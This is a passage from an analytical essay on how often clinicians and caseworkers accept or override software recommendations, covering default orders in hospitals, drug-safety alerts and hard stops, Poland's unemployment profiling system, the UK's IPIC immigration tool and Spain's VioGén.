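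Much of the selection took place after doctors had accepted the order. In Smith's summary, doctors cancelled about 10% of the orders, the palliative care team saw about 45% of the patients, and the other 45% were not seen even though their orders had not been cancelled. Some of these patients went home or died before a visit. In other cases the palliative care teams, which had little or no extra staff, chose whom to see. Citing the 9.6% cancellation rate as the rate at which people rejected the recommendation would leave out the patients the specialists decided not to visit.

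Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a default that did require a justification for opting out. An algorithm identified 562 patients with advanced cancer at an American network of clinics. Under the default, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. About 82% of these consultations were therefore default-dependent, compared with 62% in the hospital trial. Requiring a justification could explain some of the difference, but so could the different patients and clinics or the lower consultation rate under usual care. No group in the trial had the same default without the justification requirement.

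### Comparing the estimates

The table divides the increase that each default produced by the share of cases that ended with the recommended option under it.

| Default | With the default | With the earlier design | Default-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic unless the doctor ticks a box | 98% | 75% | 23% |
| Generic unless the doctor restores the brand | 95.9% | 39.7% | 59% |
| Platelet count pre-ticked | 59.4% | 7.0%, later 7.5% | 88% |
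| Hepatitis C test pre-ticked | 80.5% | 42.4% (alert) | 47% |
| Opioid prescription of 10 tablets | 43.3% | 20.6% (no default) | 52% |
| Three-day opioid supply, academic practice | 31% | 12%, or about 20% after allowing for the trend | 36% to 61% |
| Palliative consultation in hospital | 43.9% | 16.6% | 62% |

The share would be 6% or 7% for Penn's tab. For the tonsil operations, it must be at least 45%, because the default added 45.3 percentage points and at most 100% of prescriptions can have been for 12 doses.

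Existing trends can account for much of such figures, as they probably did for 8 of the 19 points at the academic practice. Healio (2016) attributes a rise of 23.1 points to Penn's checkbox, but doctors may have been moving towards generics anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by also tracking something whose default stayed the same. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, for example, compares statins, whose default supply a health system changed to 90 days, with a thyroid drug whose default it left alone.

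Only the platelet count was switched from one default to its opposite and back. Olshan, Rareshide and Patel (2018), in *Longer-Term Durability of Using Default Options in the Electronic Health Record*, describe Penn's checkbox as a change from opt-in to opt-out, but on the old screen the prescription seems to have been for whichever product the doctor picked, with no brand preselected. In a true reversal, the brand would have been the old default, and the default-dependent share would probably have been higher. The same applies to the opioid form that had no default quantity. Where the earlier design was blank or asked for a choice, the table comes closer to the share of acceptances in which the doctor would have chosen something else without a default.

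Hospitals also tend to change defaults where practice is furthest from what they want, and researchers are more likely to write up a change that worked. All nine default changes in Raban and colleagues' review improved care on the measure their researchers chose. Only one of the 18 studies in the review had a low risk of bias, and it wasn't about defaults. An ordinary pre-filled field that nobody has studied could easily have a default-dependent share closer to the 12% for the asthma patients' activity centre than to the 88% for the platelet count.

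### The reply that these defaults were good medicine

Many of these defaults led doctors to treat patients better. Generics cost less than brand-name drugs with the same active ingredient, guidelines recommend testing for hepatitis C, and the young people in Michigan took home fewer opioids without reporting more pain. If a default produces the right treatment, a hospital may not care that the doctor would have chosen something else if the default had been different.

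In the hepatitis C trial, 29 of the 1,679 patients who completed a test with the alert had active virus in their blood, or 1.7%. The pre-ticked order raised the share of patients tested by 31.8 percentage points and the share found to have active virus by about 0.4 points, so roughly 1.2% of the additional tests found an infection. That rate should have been much lower if doctors had been using the alert to pick out the patients most at risk. The numbers are small, and the increase in infections found could have been chance, but they suggest that the default reached patients whom doctors had overlooked.

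The palliative care trial supports the reply less clearly. The default did not shorten hospital stays overall. Halpern and his colleagues estimated that it shortened stays by nearly 10% among patients who saw the palliative care team only because of the default, like the default-followers in the benefits office. This estimate assumes that the default affected their stays only through the consultations. Shorter stays aren't always better for patients, and Halpern said on the podcast that he and Courtright had sworn never again to use length of stay as a trial's main outcome. Patients under the default were more likely to leave for hospice care and no more likely to die in hospital. Halpern called this suggestive, though not proof, that they got the care they wanted.

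A variant of the reply is that the low override rate under the new default reflects real agreement. Doctors may have wanted to order the tests and consultations all along but been too busy or forgotten, in which case the friction was in the old system. Comparing two defaults can't rule this out. Requiring an active choice would test it, but the hepatitis C alert, which came closest to doing so, let doctors postpone the decision.

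The defaults that produced good results were also ones that specialists had chosen using evidence from outside the log, such as guidelines or surveys of how many tablets patients actually took. Most of them applied one rule to a whole group of patients. Software that makes a separate recommendation in each case can be right on average but wrong for a particular patient, and a doctor who follows the default will accept the wrong recommendations along with the right ones. Doctors also follow poorly chosen defaults. Until October 2020, the Michigan order set proposed 30 doses, two and a half times what most patients needed, and the fall in prescribing after the change suggests that many surgeons had been accepting the old default too.

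## Drug-safety alerts, where overriding is the easy choice

A pre-ticked test goes ahead unless the doctor unticks it, but with most drug-safety alerts the default is the doctor's own prescription. Suppose she orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The software detects the conflict and interrupts her with a warning. She can cancel the drug, change the order or override the warning. Overriding usually takes a click and a choice from a menu of reasons. If she cancels, she still has to treat the patient's infection, so she has to choose another antibiotic, check the dose and enter a new order.

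Accepting a warning takes more work than overriding it, so the overrides may include alerts that nobody read. The earlier formula for override rates applies here to acceptance rates, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many alerts doctors read.

### How often clinicians override

By 2006, published studies had found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

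Override rates in two large hospital logs are near or above the top of that range. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received in 2023. They overrode 98.9% and accepted the other 1,074.

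The Riyadh software generated more than three alerts for every drug physicians ordered for inpatients. Almost 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A physician who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each extra tablet as a duplicate.

### How panels judge an override

To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians review patients' records for a sample of them. The reviewers first agree on written criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. They might approve an override if the patient had already taken the drug safely, or if the doctor said she would monitor the patient and the guidelines supported that. In Riyadh, two reviewers judged 307 overrides separately, discussed their disagreements, and approved 79%.

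In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, panels judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even for a single type of alert, drug-interaction warnings, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. The drugs and patients differed, but the panels also wrote their own criteria. A high kappa shows only that reviewers within a study applied the same criteria in the same way.

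Poly and colleagues include a study of outpatient practices by Nanji and others, which is more useful for comparing types of alert because all its alerts came from the same practices.

| Subject of the alert | Share of alerts that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
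| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode the allergy, age and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers approved most of the allergy overrides and hardly any of the kidney ones. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell which alerts clinicians were wrong to dismiss.

The share of overrides that a panel approves doesn't measure judgement either. If 80 of 100 alerts are false alarms, a doctor who overrides all 100 without reading them will have made 80 appropriate overrides, so a panel will approve 80%. The 79% in Riyadh could therefore come from physicians who read every alert and sometimes misjudged it, or from physicians who read none in a system where about four in five alerts were false alarms. A panel could help separate these cases by also reviewing the alerts that doctors accepted. If those were much more often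 valid than the overridden ones, the doctors must have been telling valid alerts from false alarms.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, so by the formula they must have read at least that share. Even among the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, reviewers approved 68.2% of the 496 overrides they examined, though that figure too depends on how many of the alerts were valid. The other 158 overrides put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

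### Reasons that explain nothing

The Riyadh software required physicians who overrode an alert to choose a reason from a menu, then offered a box for free text. Physicians chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override" for another 43.3%. Together, these two choices covered 81% of overrides, and neither explains why the physician thought the drug was safe.

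Physicians used the free-text box for only 13,461 of the 4.2 million overrides. Alsaidan and colleagues found nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh" in 68% of those entries. Some of the rest, such as "DR DECISOON", were hardly more informative.

The reasons recorded in Alabama look better, but they may be unreliable. Prescribers gave "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8% of overrides and "Essential therapy, will take precautions" for 14.8%. But physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that false alarms are so common that they often know when one is coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The log may therefore record a clinical justification because a physician left the override form's default in place. The panels' verdicts are also less reliable where reviewers gave weight to the stated reason.

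A rule that staff must give reasons for overrides doesn't show how much effort an override takes. In Cox and colleagues' discharge experiment, people who had to give reasons for overruling the software behaved differently from those who didn't have to. Physicians in Riyadh overrode 95% of alerts under the same kind of rule, probably because the system accepted any entry and typing "CCCC" was quicker than cancelling a prescription. To judge whether a reasons box discourages overrides, an organisation needs to check what people write in it and whether anybody reads it.

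*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, repeats conflicting design advice. It lists both asking users for reasons when they depart from a recommendation and reducing clicks and free-text typing.

### A trial that made overriding difficult

Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested what would happen if overriding an alert took real effort. They chose the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which Strom considered one of the very few interactions that matter. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

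A soft stop warns the doctor about such an order but lets her continue. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the action altogether or requires a third party to permit it. Strom's team built what they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

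The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard stop or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
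| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The override rate, counted as reorders divided by alerts, was half as high with the nearly hard stop as under usual practice. Because the researchers assigned clinicians at random, this is much stronger evidence that the design changed behaviour than a comparison of two hospitals would be. If the nearly hard stop never made clinicians more likely to reorder, then about half of the overrides under usual practice happened only because overriding was easy.

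The ten-minute limit makes that estimate uncertain. Some of Strom's 111 desired responses may have been orders that clinicians placed again after half an hour, as physicians often did later in Park and colleagues' study. A pharmacist's call may also have changed some prescriptions in the comparison group after the ten minutes. Both problems would make the nearly hard stop look more effective than it was.

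The university's review board, which oversees the ethics of research on patients, stopped the trial early, in February 2007, because four patients in the intervention group got urgent treatment late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm. The board had originally refused to approve the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that the board thought it unethical to leave other patients with the pharmacist's intervention.

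Some patients need both drugs. Strom gave the example of people with HIV, and said that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received the combination. If a clinician gave up on an order that such a patient needed and didn't try again within ten minutes, the trial would have counted that as a desired response. The rise in desired responses from 13.5% to 57.2% therefore combines clinicians who agreed with the warning, clinicians who hadn't noticed it mattered until the software stopped them, and clinicians who thought the patient needed the drug but couldn't easily order it. There were four delays in 194 alerts, or about one in 50. The trial mainly measured prescribing, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the patients who avoided the combination gained more than these four lost.

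### Later evidence on hard stops

Other hospitals have had better results. In Powers and colleagues' review, 79% of the studies that measured health outcomes found an improvement, as did 88% of those that measured how clinicians provided care. Four studies compared a hard stop with a soft stop, and the hard stop worked better in three. Eleven studies reported unintended consequences. According to TechTarget's summary of the review, clinicians at one hospital accepted hard stops well, and the researchers thought this was probably because the alerts were rare.

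*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, whatever the kind of alert. It treats Strom's trial as an exception because of the delays. It also describes an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery, and wound infections rose afterward. It is evidently easier to change what doctors prescribe than to be sure the change is right for each patient.

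The difficulty of overriding an alert can affect a hospital's override rate more than its doctors' opinions do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alerts. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. The hospital used higher levels for problems it considered more serious, so part of the difference reflects how dangerous the prescriptions seemed. But according to the paper, many prescriptions for inappropriate conditions went through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. Across all three levels, doctors overrode 67% of 123,914 alerts. The hospital could probably raise or lower that figure by moving alerts from one level to another.

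### Irrelevant alerts and automatic overriding

People who defend high override rates usually argue that most alerts deserve to be overridden. In a review summarised by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimates of how often alerts are clinically relevant range from 8% to 83%. At the Alabama hospital, 90% of the allergy alerts were for a drug other than the one on the patient's allergy list, usually a chemically related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it since the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could perhaps safely switch off 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

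Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had a record of taking the drug and 98.8% when the patient had none, which suggests that they weren't relying on knowledge that the patient tolerated it. They overrode 98.7% when the prescribed drug exactly matched the one on the allergy list, and 98.5% when the listed reaction was potentially life-threatening. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that staff may be overriding automatically. Patients with no record of taking the drug could have taken it at another hospital, and many recorded allergies are really side effects such as nausea. But if doctors were considering each alert, a drug new to the patient or a dangerous reaction would probably have changed more than one decision in 200.

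Doctors elsewhere have been more selective. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* reports that doctors overrode between 72% and 76% of alerts for a drug listed as an allergy, compared with about 91% of alerts for related drugs. The override rates by severity, 87.8% for life-threatening reactions and 89% for others, also suggest that doctors paid little attention to the danger, but they hide the doctors' greater caution about listed drugs because 87% of the alerts were for related ones.

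The difference was much larger in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), which studied warnings based on patients' genetic tests. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about common painkillers. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had previously been prescribed that kind of painkiller, but only 4% for patients who hadn't. Clinicians could override these alerts too, but they mostly didn't when the warning was specific to the patient and contained new information.

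Researchers often call automatic overriding "alert fatigue", but seldom measure it. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one defined it, and that one used the number of alerts as a proxy. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality grades the evidence as moderate for high override rates, low for inappropriate overrides and very low for alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose detecting fatigue by a sustained fall in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately. They also suggest that similar override rates for every type of alert would point to fatigue, while different rates would point to misjudgement or poor design of particular alerts. By that second test, the Alabama hospital's allergy alerts look like a case of fatigue, but the outpatient practices' alerts do not. The test can mislead, though, because doctors who read every alert would also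 override all types at similar rates if all types were equally useless.

Irrelevant alerts can cause automatic overriding, so the two explanations don't really compete. If few alerts matter, a doctor may not remember a useful one among the last handful she saw, much like the people in Roth and colleagues' experiment who abandoned a good default. She may then start overriding alerts before reading them, and once this becomes a habit, she will override the valid ones too.

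Removing the false alarms should help in either case. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at catching real problems. Switching off the alerts that doctors override most is riskier. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that doctors in one hospital differed in how much they knew about the drugs, and departments in how routinely they monitored patients who took them. An interaction warning may be useless on a ward that already checks patients' blood every day but necessary on other wards.

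## Low override rates in caseworker systems

Government caseworkers can often accept a software recommendation with a click but have to write something to reject it, whereas doctors can override most drug-safety alerts with a click. The best-documented example comes from Poland, where job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Clerks could change the software's result, but early figures suggest they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

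### How Poland profiled unemployed people

Polish job centres could not afford to help most of the people who registered with them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received training, subsidised work or similar support. The law gave priority to people at particular risk, such as the long-term unemployed, but about 90% of those registered belonged to a priority group, so local staff still had to choose. The labour ministry wanted more control over these choices. It had no direct authority over the job centres, which belonged to local government, so it acted through legislation and the software that every centre used.

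Profiling began with an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe its 24-question questionnaire in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software filled in eight answers from data the job centre already held, such as age, education and time out of work. The clerk asked the other 16 as open questions and matched each reply to a list of preset answers. For example, a clerk might ask a woman what she was ready to do to improve her chances of finding a job. The list included moving house, going abroad and working without a contract, but she had to think of these herself. The ministry advised clerks to keep the list hidden because it feared people would choose answers to get the help they wanted.

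In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska set out the scoring, which the ministry had kept secret until a campaign group took it to court. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and higher totals supposedly meant worse prospects. Women got one point for their sex. The maximum was 155 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third.

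| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for registering | To obtain a pre-retirement benefit | 8 |
| | To obtain health insurance | 4 |
| | To receive suitable job offers | 0 |
| Would you register if you already had health insurance? | No | 4 |
| | Yes | 0 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own? | No chance, the job centre should find me work | 7 |
| | I have a chance, but need support | 0 |

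A woman who registered for health insurance, wouldn't have come otherwise and thought that the job centre should find her work would have 16 points, including one for being a woman. Seven more points would put her in the second profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain that the software split the answers into two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness", and applied coefficients to them, so simply adding the points gives only an approximation.

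The profile determined what a person could apply for and how long their return-to-work plan could last. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) gives the time limits.

| Profile | Supposed prospects | Available help | Longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | Mainly job placement, with training or a business grant if the job centre thought it justified | 180 days |
| Second | Average | The full range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised work | 540 days |
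| Third | Poor | Outsourced services and special programmes, which few job centres offered | 720 days |

The ministry based these profiles on target proportions, not on a prediction of who would find work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that it had tried different versions of the formula on pilot data until about 20% of people fell into the first profile, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Clerks who accepted a result were therefore accepting a classification based on a quota, whether or not they knew it.

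The actual shares missed these targets. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts between 2% and 5% of people in the first profile, about two thirds in the second and around 30% in the third. People in the third profile lost access to most programmes, but they kept their free health insurance and no longer had to look for work. That suited some of them: according to Flaszyńska, 41% of people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance as their main reason.

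### The screen and the override rate

When the clerk had answered every question, the software proposed a profile. She could accept it without giving a reason. To change it, she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it kept a record of every altered profile.

In 2015 the ministry told job-centre directors that clerks had altered the profile in 0.58% of profiling cases. This seems to be the source of AlgorithmWatch's figure of "just under 1 in 100", which it attributes to early statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a later figure of "below 4 per cent", so the rate may have risen after the first year, but it remained low.

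In the same ministry figures, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. About half therefore knew how to override the software and were occasionally willing to, so the low rate can't be due mainly to the override being hard to find. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. If each had profiled that many, a rate of 0.58% would come to about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or 2.8 for each counsellor who made any.

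The rate also leaves out ways clerks could give someone different help without rejecting the software's result. The profiling regulation, as given in ops.pl's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2016), let a job centre set a new profile if a person's circumstances changed while she was following her plan. A clerk who regretted a result could wait for such a change and profile the person again. Job centres could also give people in the first profile some of the help meant for the second, if they considered this justified.

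### Why clerks seldom changed a profile

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks were reluctant to override a system that many of them criticised. They concluded that the reluctance depended on the setting. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She contrasts these with mental limitations, which most earlier research had used to explain over-reliance on software.

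The policy was ambiguous because the ministry gave clerks the final decision but had promoted the software as an objective replacement for their subjective judgement. Its handbook said they could change a result when a person's attitude didn't seem to match her answers, a narrow reason based on suspicion. When people contested their profiles, the authorities could present the result as automatic, but not if a clerk had changed it. In one case in the NSA database of Polish administrative court rulings, a regional governor defended a woman's third profile by saying that it followed from her answers and not from the clerk's subjective assessment.

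The software added friction because clerks had to type only when they changed a recommendation. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say the justification put clerks off both because it took time and because the ministry could inspect it. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The green warning is clearer evidence of fear than the justification, because it took no time to dismiss and told clerks only that somebody might be watching.

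Clerks were under severe time pressure. At one understaffed job centre, interviews took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. Nationwide, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If typing a justification took three minutes, it would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

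A clerk in a hurry may not want to explain an objection, or may never form one. AlgorithmWatch says clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, which suggests many never formed an objection. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became routine over time.

Managers and financial incentives also influenced clerks. Job centres that did well at getting people into work received extra funds, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about encouraging staff to "pick raisins" by offering training to motivated people in the first profile. The law allowed this as an exception, so staff did not need to move these people to the second profile.

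Clerks had even less reason to move people out of the third profile. Some believed that most people in it had registered only for the health insurance, and met them as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor called the profile "a big plus" because "I don't have to take care of them". A clerk with this attitude might accept a third profile even if she doubted the score. The justification form would play no part in her decision, and her acceptance wouldn't show that she thought the person unemployable.

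The clerk's role had also changed. Before 2014 she checked whether people met legal criteria such as age or length of unemployment. Under profiling, she had to judge how motivated they were, with no legal rule to guide her and often in a room she shared with colleagues. Clerks and job centres differed in how much responsibility they took for the result, so a national override rate combines different practices. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

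All job centres used the same software, so this research can't show how many results clerks would have changed if they hadn't had to enter a justification. Requiring one doesn't always keep override rates low, since officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in Kentucky often overrode strong defaults. In Poland, clerks also held only short interviews, faced possible ministry checks and benefited from some of the results they accepted.

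### Changing the answers instead of the result

A clerk who disagreed with a profile could also have avoided it by choosing different answers. Suppose a man has 62 points, enough for the third profile, and seven of them come from saying that he has no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for him. If the clerk decides he meant that he had a chance but needed support, his total falls to 55, the software proposes the second profile, and she accepts it without an override appearing in the log.

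Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that clerks sometimes used the questionnaire answers to influence the result. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which mentioned homelessness or a criminal record. A counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" when a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" when it was personal hygiene. Another counsellor kept asking questions until she found a difficulty that was on the list. Some clerks made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

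People also gave conditional answers. A man might say he would commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the clerk had to decide whether that counted as being ready to commute. Clerks sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer.

Many of these choices were attempts to fit a complicated life into a short list, and the clerk may have had no particular profile in mind. But GISWatch reports that staff sometimes deliberately adjusted the profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Flaszyńska writes that after the questionnaire began to circulate online, some unemployed people also prepared answers that would get them into the third profile.

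Changing an answer took no extra time, because the clerk had to choose one anyway. It was also hard to detect, because the person being interviewed couldn't see what the clerk had ticked and nobody recorded the conversation. According to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), a ruling of Poland's constitutional court, the ministry argued against a right of appeal because an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded interview. A supervisor who suspected a clerk of steering the answers would have had the same difficulty.

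The override rate therefore understates how often clerks acted on their disagreements, though nobody knows by how much. Removing the justification form might also have raised the override rate without changing the help most people got. A clerk who used to tick a more favourable answer could have ticked the accurate one and then changed the profile openly, which would have given the job centre more accurate data.

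The ministry might have found signs of steering in its own records. If clerks were steering people out of the third profile, unusually many totals would fall just below the cut-off and unusually few just above it. But this check works best when clerks know how each answer is scored. A clerk who didn't know could still guess that "I'm not ready to do anything" would count against someone, but she couldn't tell when she had done enough to change the profile, so the pattern in the totals would be less obvious.

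In the ÖAW seminar announcement *Human in the Loop* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska also presents the Polish case as evidence that staff relied too much on the algorithm's advice. The short interviews and the accounts of offices that deferred to the computer support her view. The low override rate is weaker evidence, because it would be just as low at a job centre where clerks chose the profile first and then picked answers to fit it.

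### Whether clerks agreed with the profiles

In spring 2016 the ministry surveyed job centres about profiling, and 327 replied. These centres were accepting more than 96% of the software's results. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6% of the centres said profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say whether it was useful. About 80% wanted the rules changed.

The survey is good evidence that clerks could accept results without approving of the system, but weaker evidence that they disagreed with individual results. The most common complaint, from 87.8% of job centres, was that the law assigned the wrong forms of help to each profile. A clerk could agree that a man belonged in the third profile and still think it absurd that he couldn't have a training course. She could have tried to get him the course by changing his profile, but she would have had to justify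 in writing a classification she didn't believe.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that at most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and there were doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers. The auditors thought this could have led to wrong profiles. They did not establish how many profiles were wrong, so their findings can't be compared with the override rate.

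The ministry's change to the formula allows a rough test of whether clerks changed the result whenever they disagreed with the software. The ministry expected the move from a 20–60–20 split to a 15–70–15 split to affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. If clerks had a firm view of which profile suited each person, that view could match at most one of the two results for anyone whose profile moved. Clerks who acted on every disagreement would therefore have produced override rates under the two formulas that added up to more than 10%. If both rates were below 4%, they added up to less than 8%, which is too low to fit that pattern.

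If clerks worked with both versions, they can't have both held firm views about everyone and recorded every disagreement. The test doesn't show that they suppressed objections. The people whose profiles changed were presumably close to a cut-off, so a clerk might reasonably have accepted either result, and clerks might also have steered the answers. The 10% was a forecast, and the mix of people registering may have changed between the two periods. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat the override rate as a measure of how often the software matched a clerk's independent judgement.

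Successful appeals could have provided another check, but the law gave people no separate appeal against a profile. The constitutional court accepted this in its 2018 ruling, but struck down the legal basis for profiling because the rules on what personal data to collect belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. Some people complained through general administrative law, and courts could look at a profile when someone lost their unemployed status. These routes will have helped few of the people who simply received less help than they needed.

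Profiling ended in June 2019, but the questionnaire stayed in the software as an optional aid. Clerks no longer have to produce a score. They can now type answers in their own words and have the software fill in a new questionnaire from a person's previous one. Clerks can ignore a result they disagree with, since it no longer restricts what help a person can get.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

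The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for immigration action. As on the Polish screen, officials have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation.

Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool that officials use when reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists nine IPIC manuals and training documents among the evidence, at least eight of them redacted. It lists no decision by the ICO.

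The Home Office has replied that staff review every case and have no targets for accepting recommendations. If so, unread cases can't explain a low rejection rate, but officials may still accept some recommendations they disagree with. Having no targets removes one possible reason to do so. Polish clerks had other reasons, such as the time it took to write a justification and the worry that somebody might question it.

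The Home Office does not appear to have published an acceptance rate for IPIC. A single figure would be hard to interpret because several teams use the tool and make different decisions. The training documents include separate guides for staff who handle reporting and offender management and for a directorate that deals with interventions and sanctions. A high acceptance rate in a large team could hide frequent rejections in a small one. The Home Office explains that "accept" means an immigration action is appropriate, but this does not establish whether the official also agrees that the case should come before others.

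Manuals are good evidence of how an organisation intends people to use its software. They can show whether a rejection needs a reason, who can see that reason and what training staff receive. The Polish handbook contained all that researchers needed to know about the justification and the green warning. According to the handbook, clerks were supposed to choose the answers that matched what people said. Researchers learned only from interviews that clerks sometimes chose answers to get the result they wanted.

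Administrative records have a different weakness, which is that they don't show what a clerk thought of a result she accepted or what the jobseeker had said. The Polish logs showed how many results clerks changed and how long interviews took, and could have shown whether some job centres changed far more than others. The Polish researchers had both kinds of evidence as well as interviews. For IPIC, the public has the manuals but not the records, so it can see that rejecting takes more effort than accepting but not how many decisions that affects.

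IPIC has separate manuals for managers and caseworkers, which raises the question of what managers can see. If they can see each official's rejections, having to write a reason may discourage officials through fear as well as effort. If they see only totals, effort is the likelier explanation. The Home Office could help settle this by publishing what managers see and each team's rejection rate. Whether a click of this kind legally counts as human involvement is a separate question.

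### VioGén and RisCanvi

Some systems let staff change a result in only one direction. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers could raise the software's risk level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

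Officers can raise a risk level but not lower it, so the other 5% were all increases. An officer who thinks a level is too high has no way to record that. Suppose that officers think 50 of 1,000 risk levels are too low and 50 are too high. If they raise every level they think is too low, the override rate is 5%, but they disagree with 10% of the levels. The rule may still be sensible, since underestimating the danger could lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it mainly wastes police time. But it makes the 95% a poor measure of agreement. The calculation should also exclude cases that already have the highest level, because officers could not override them.

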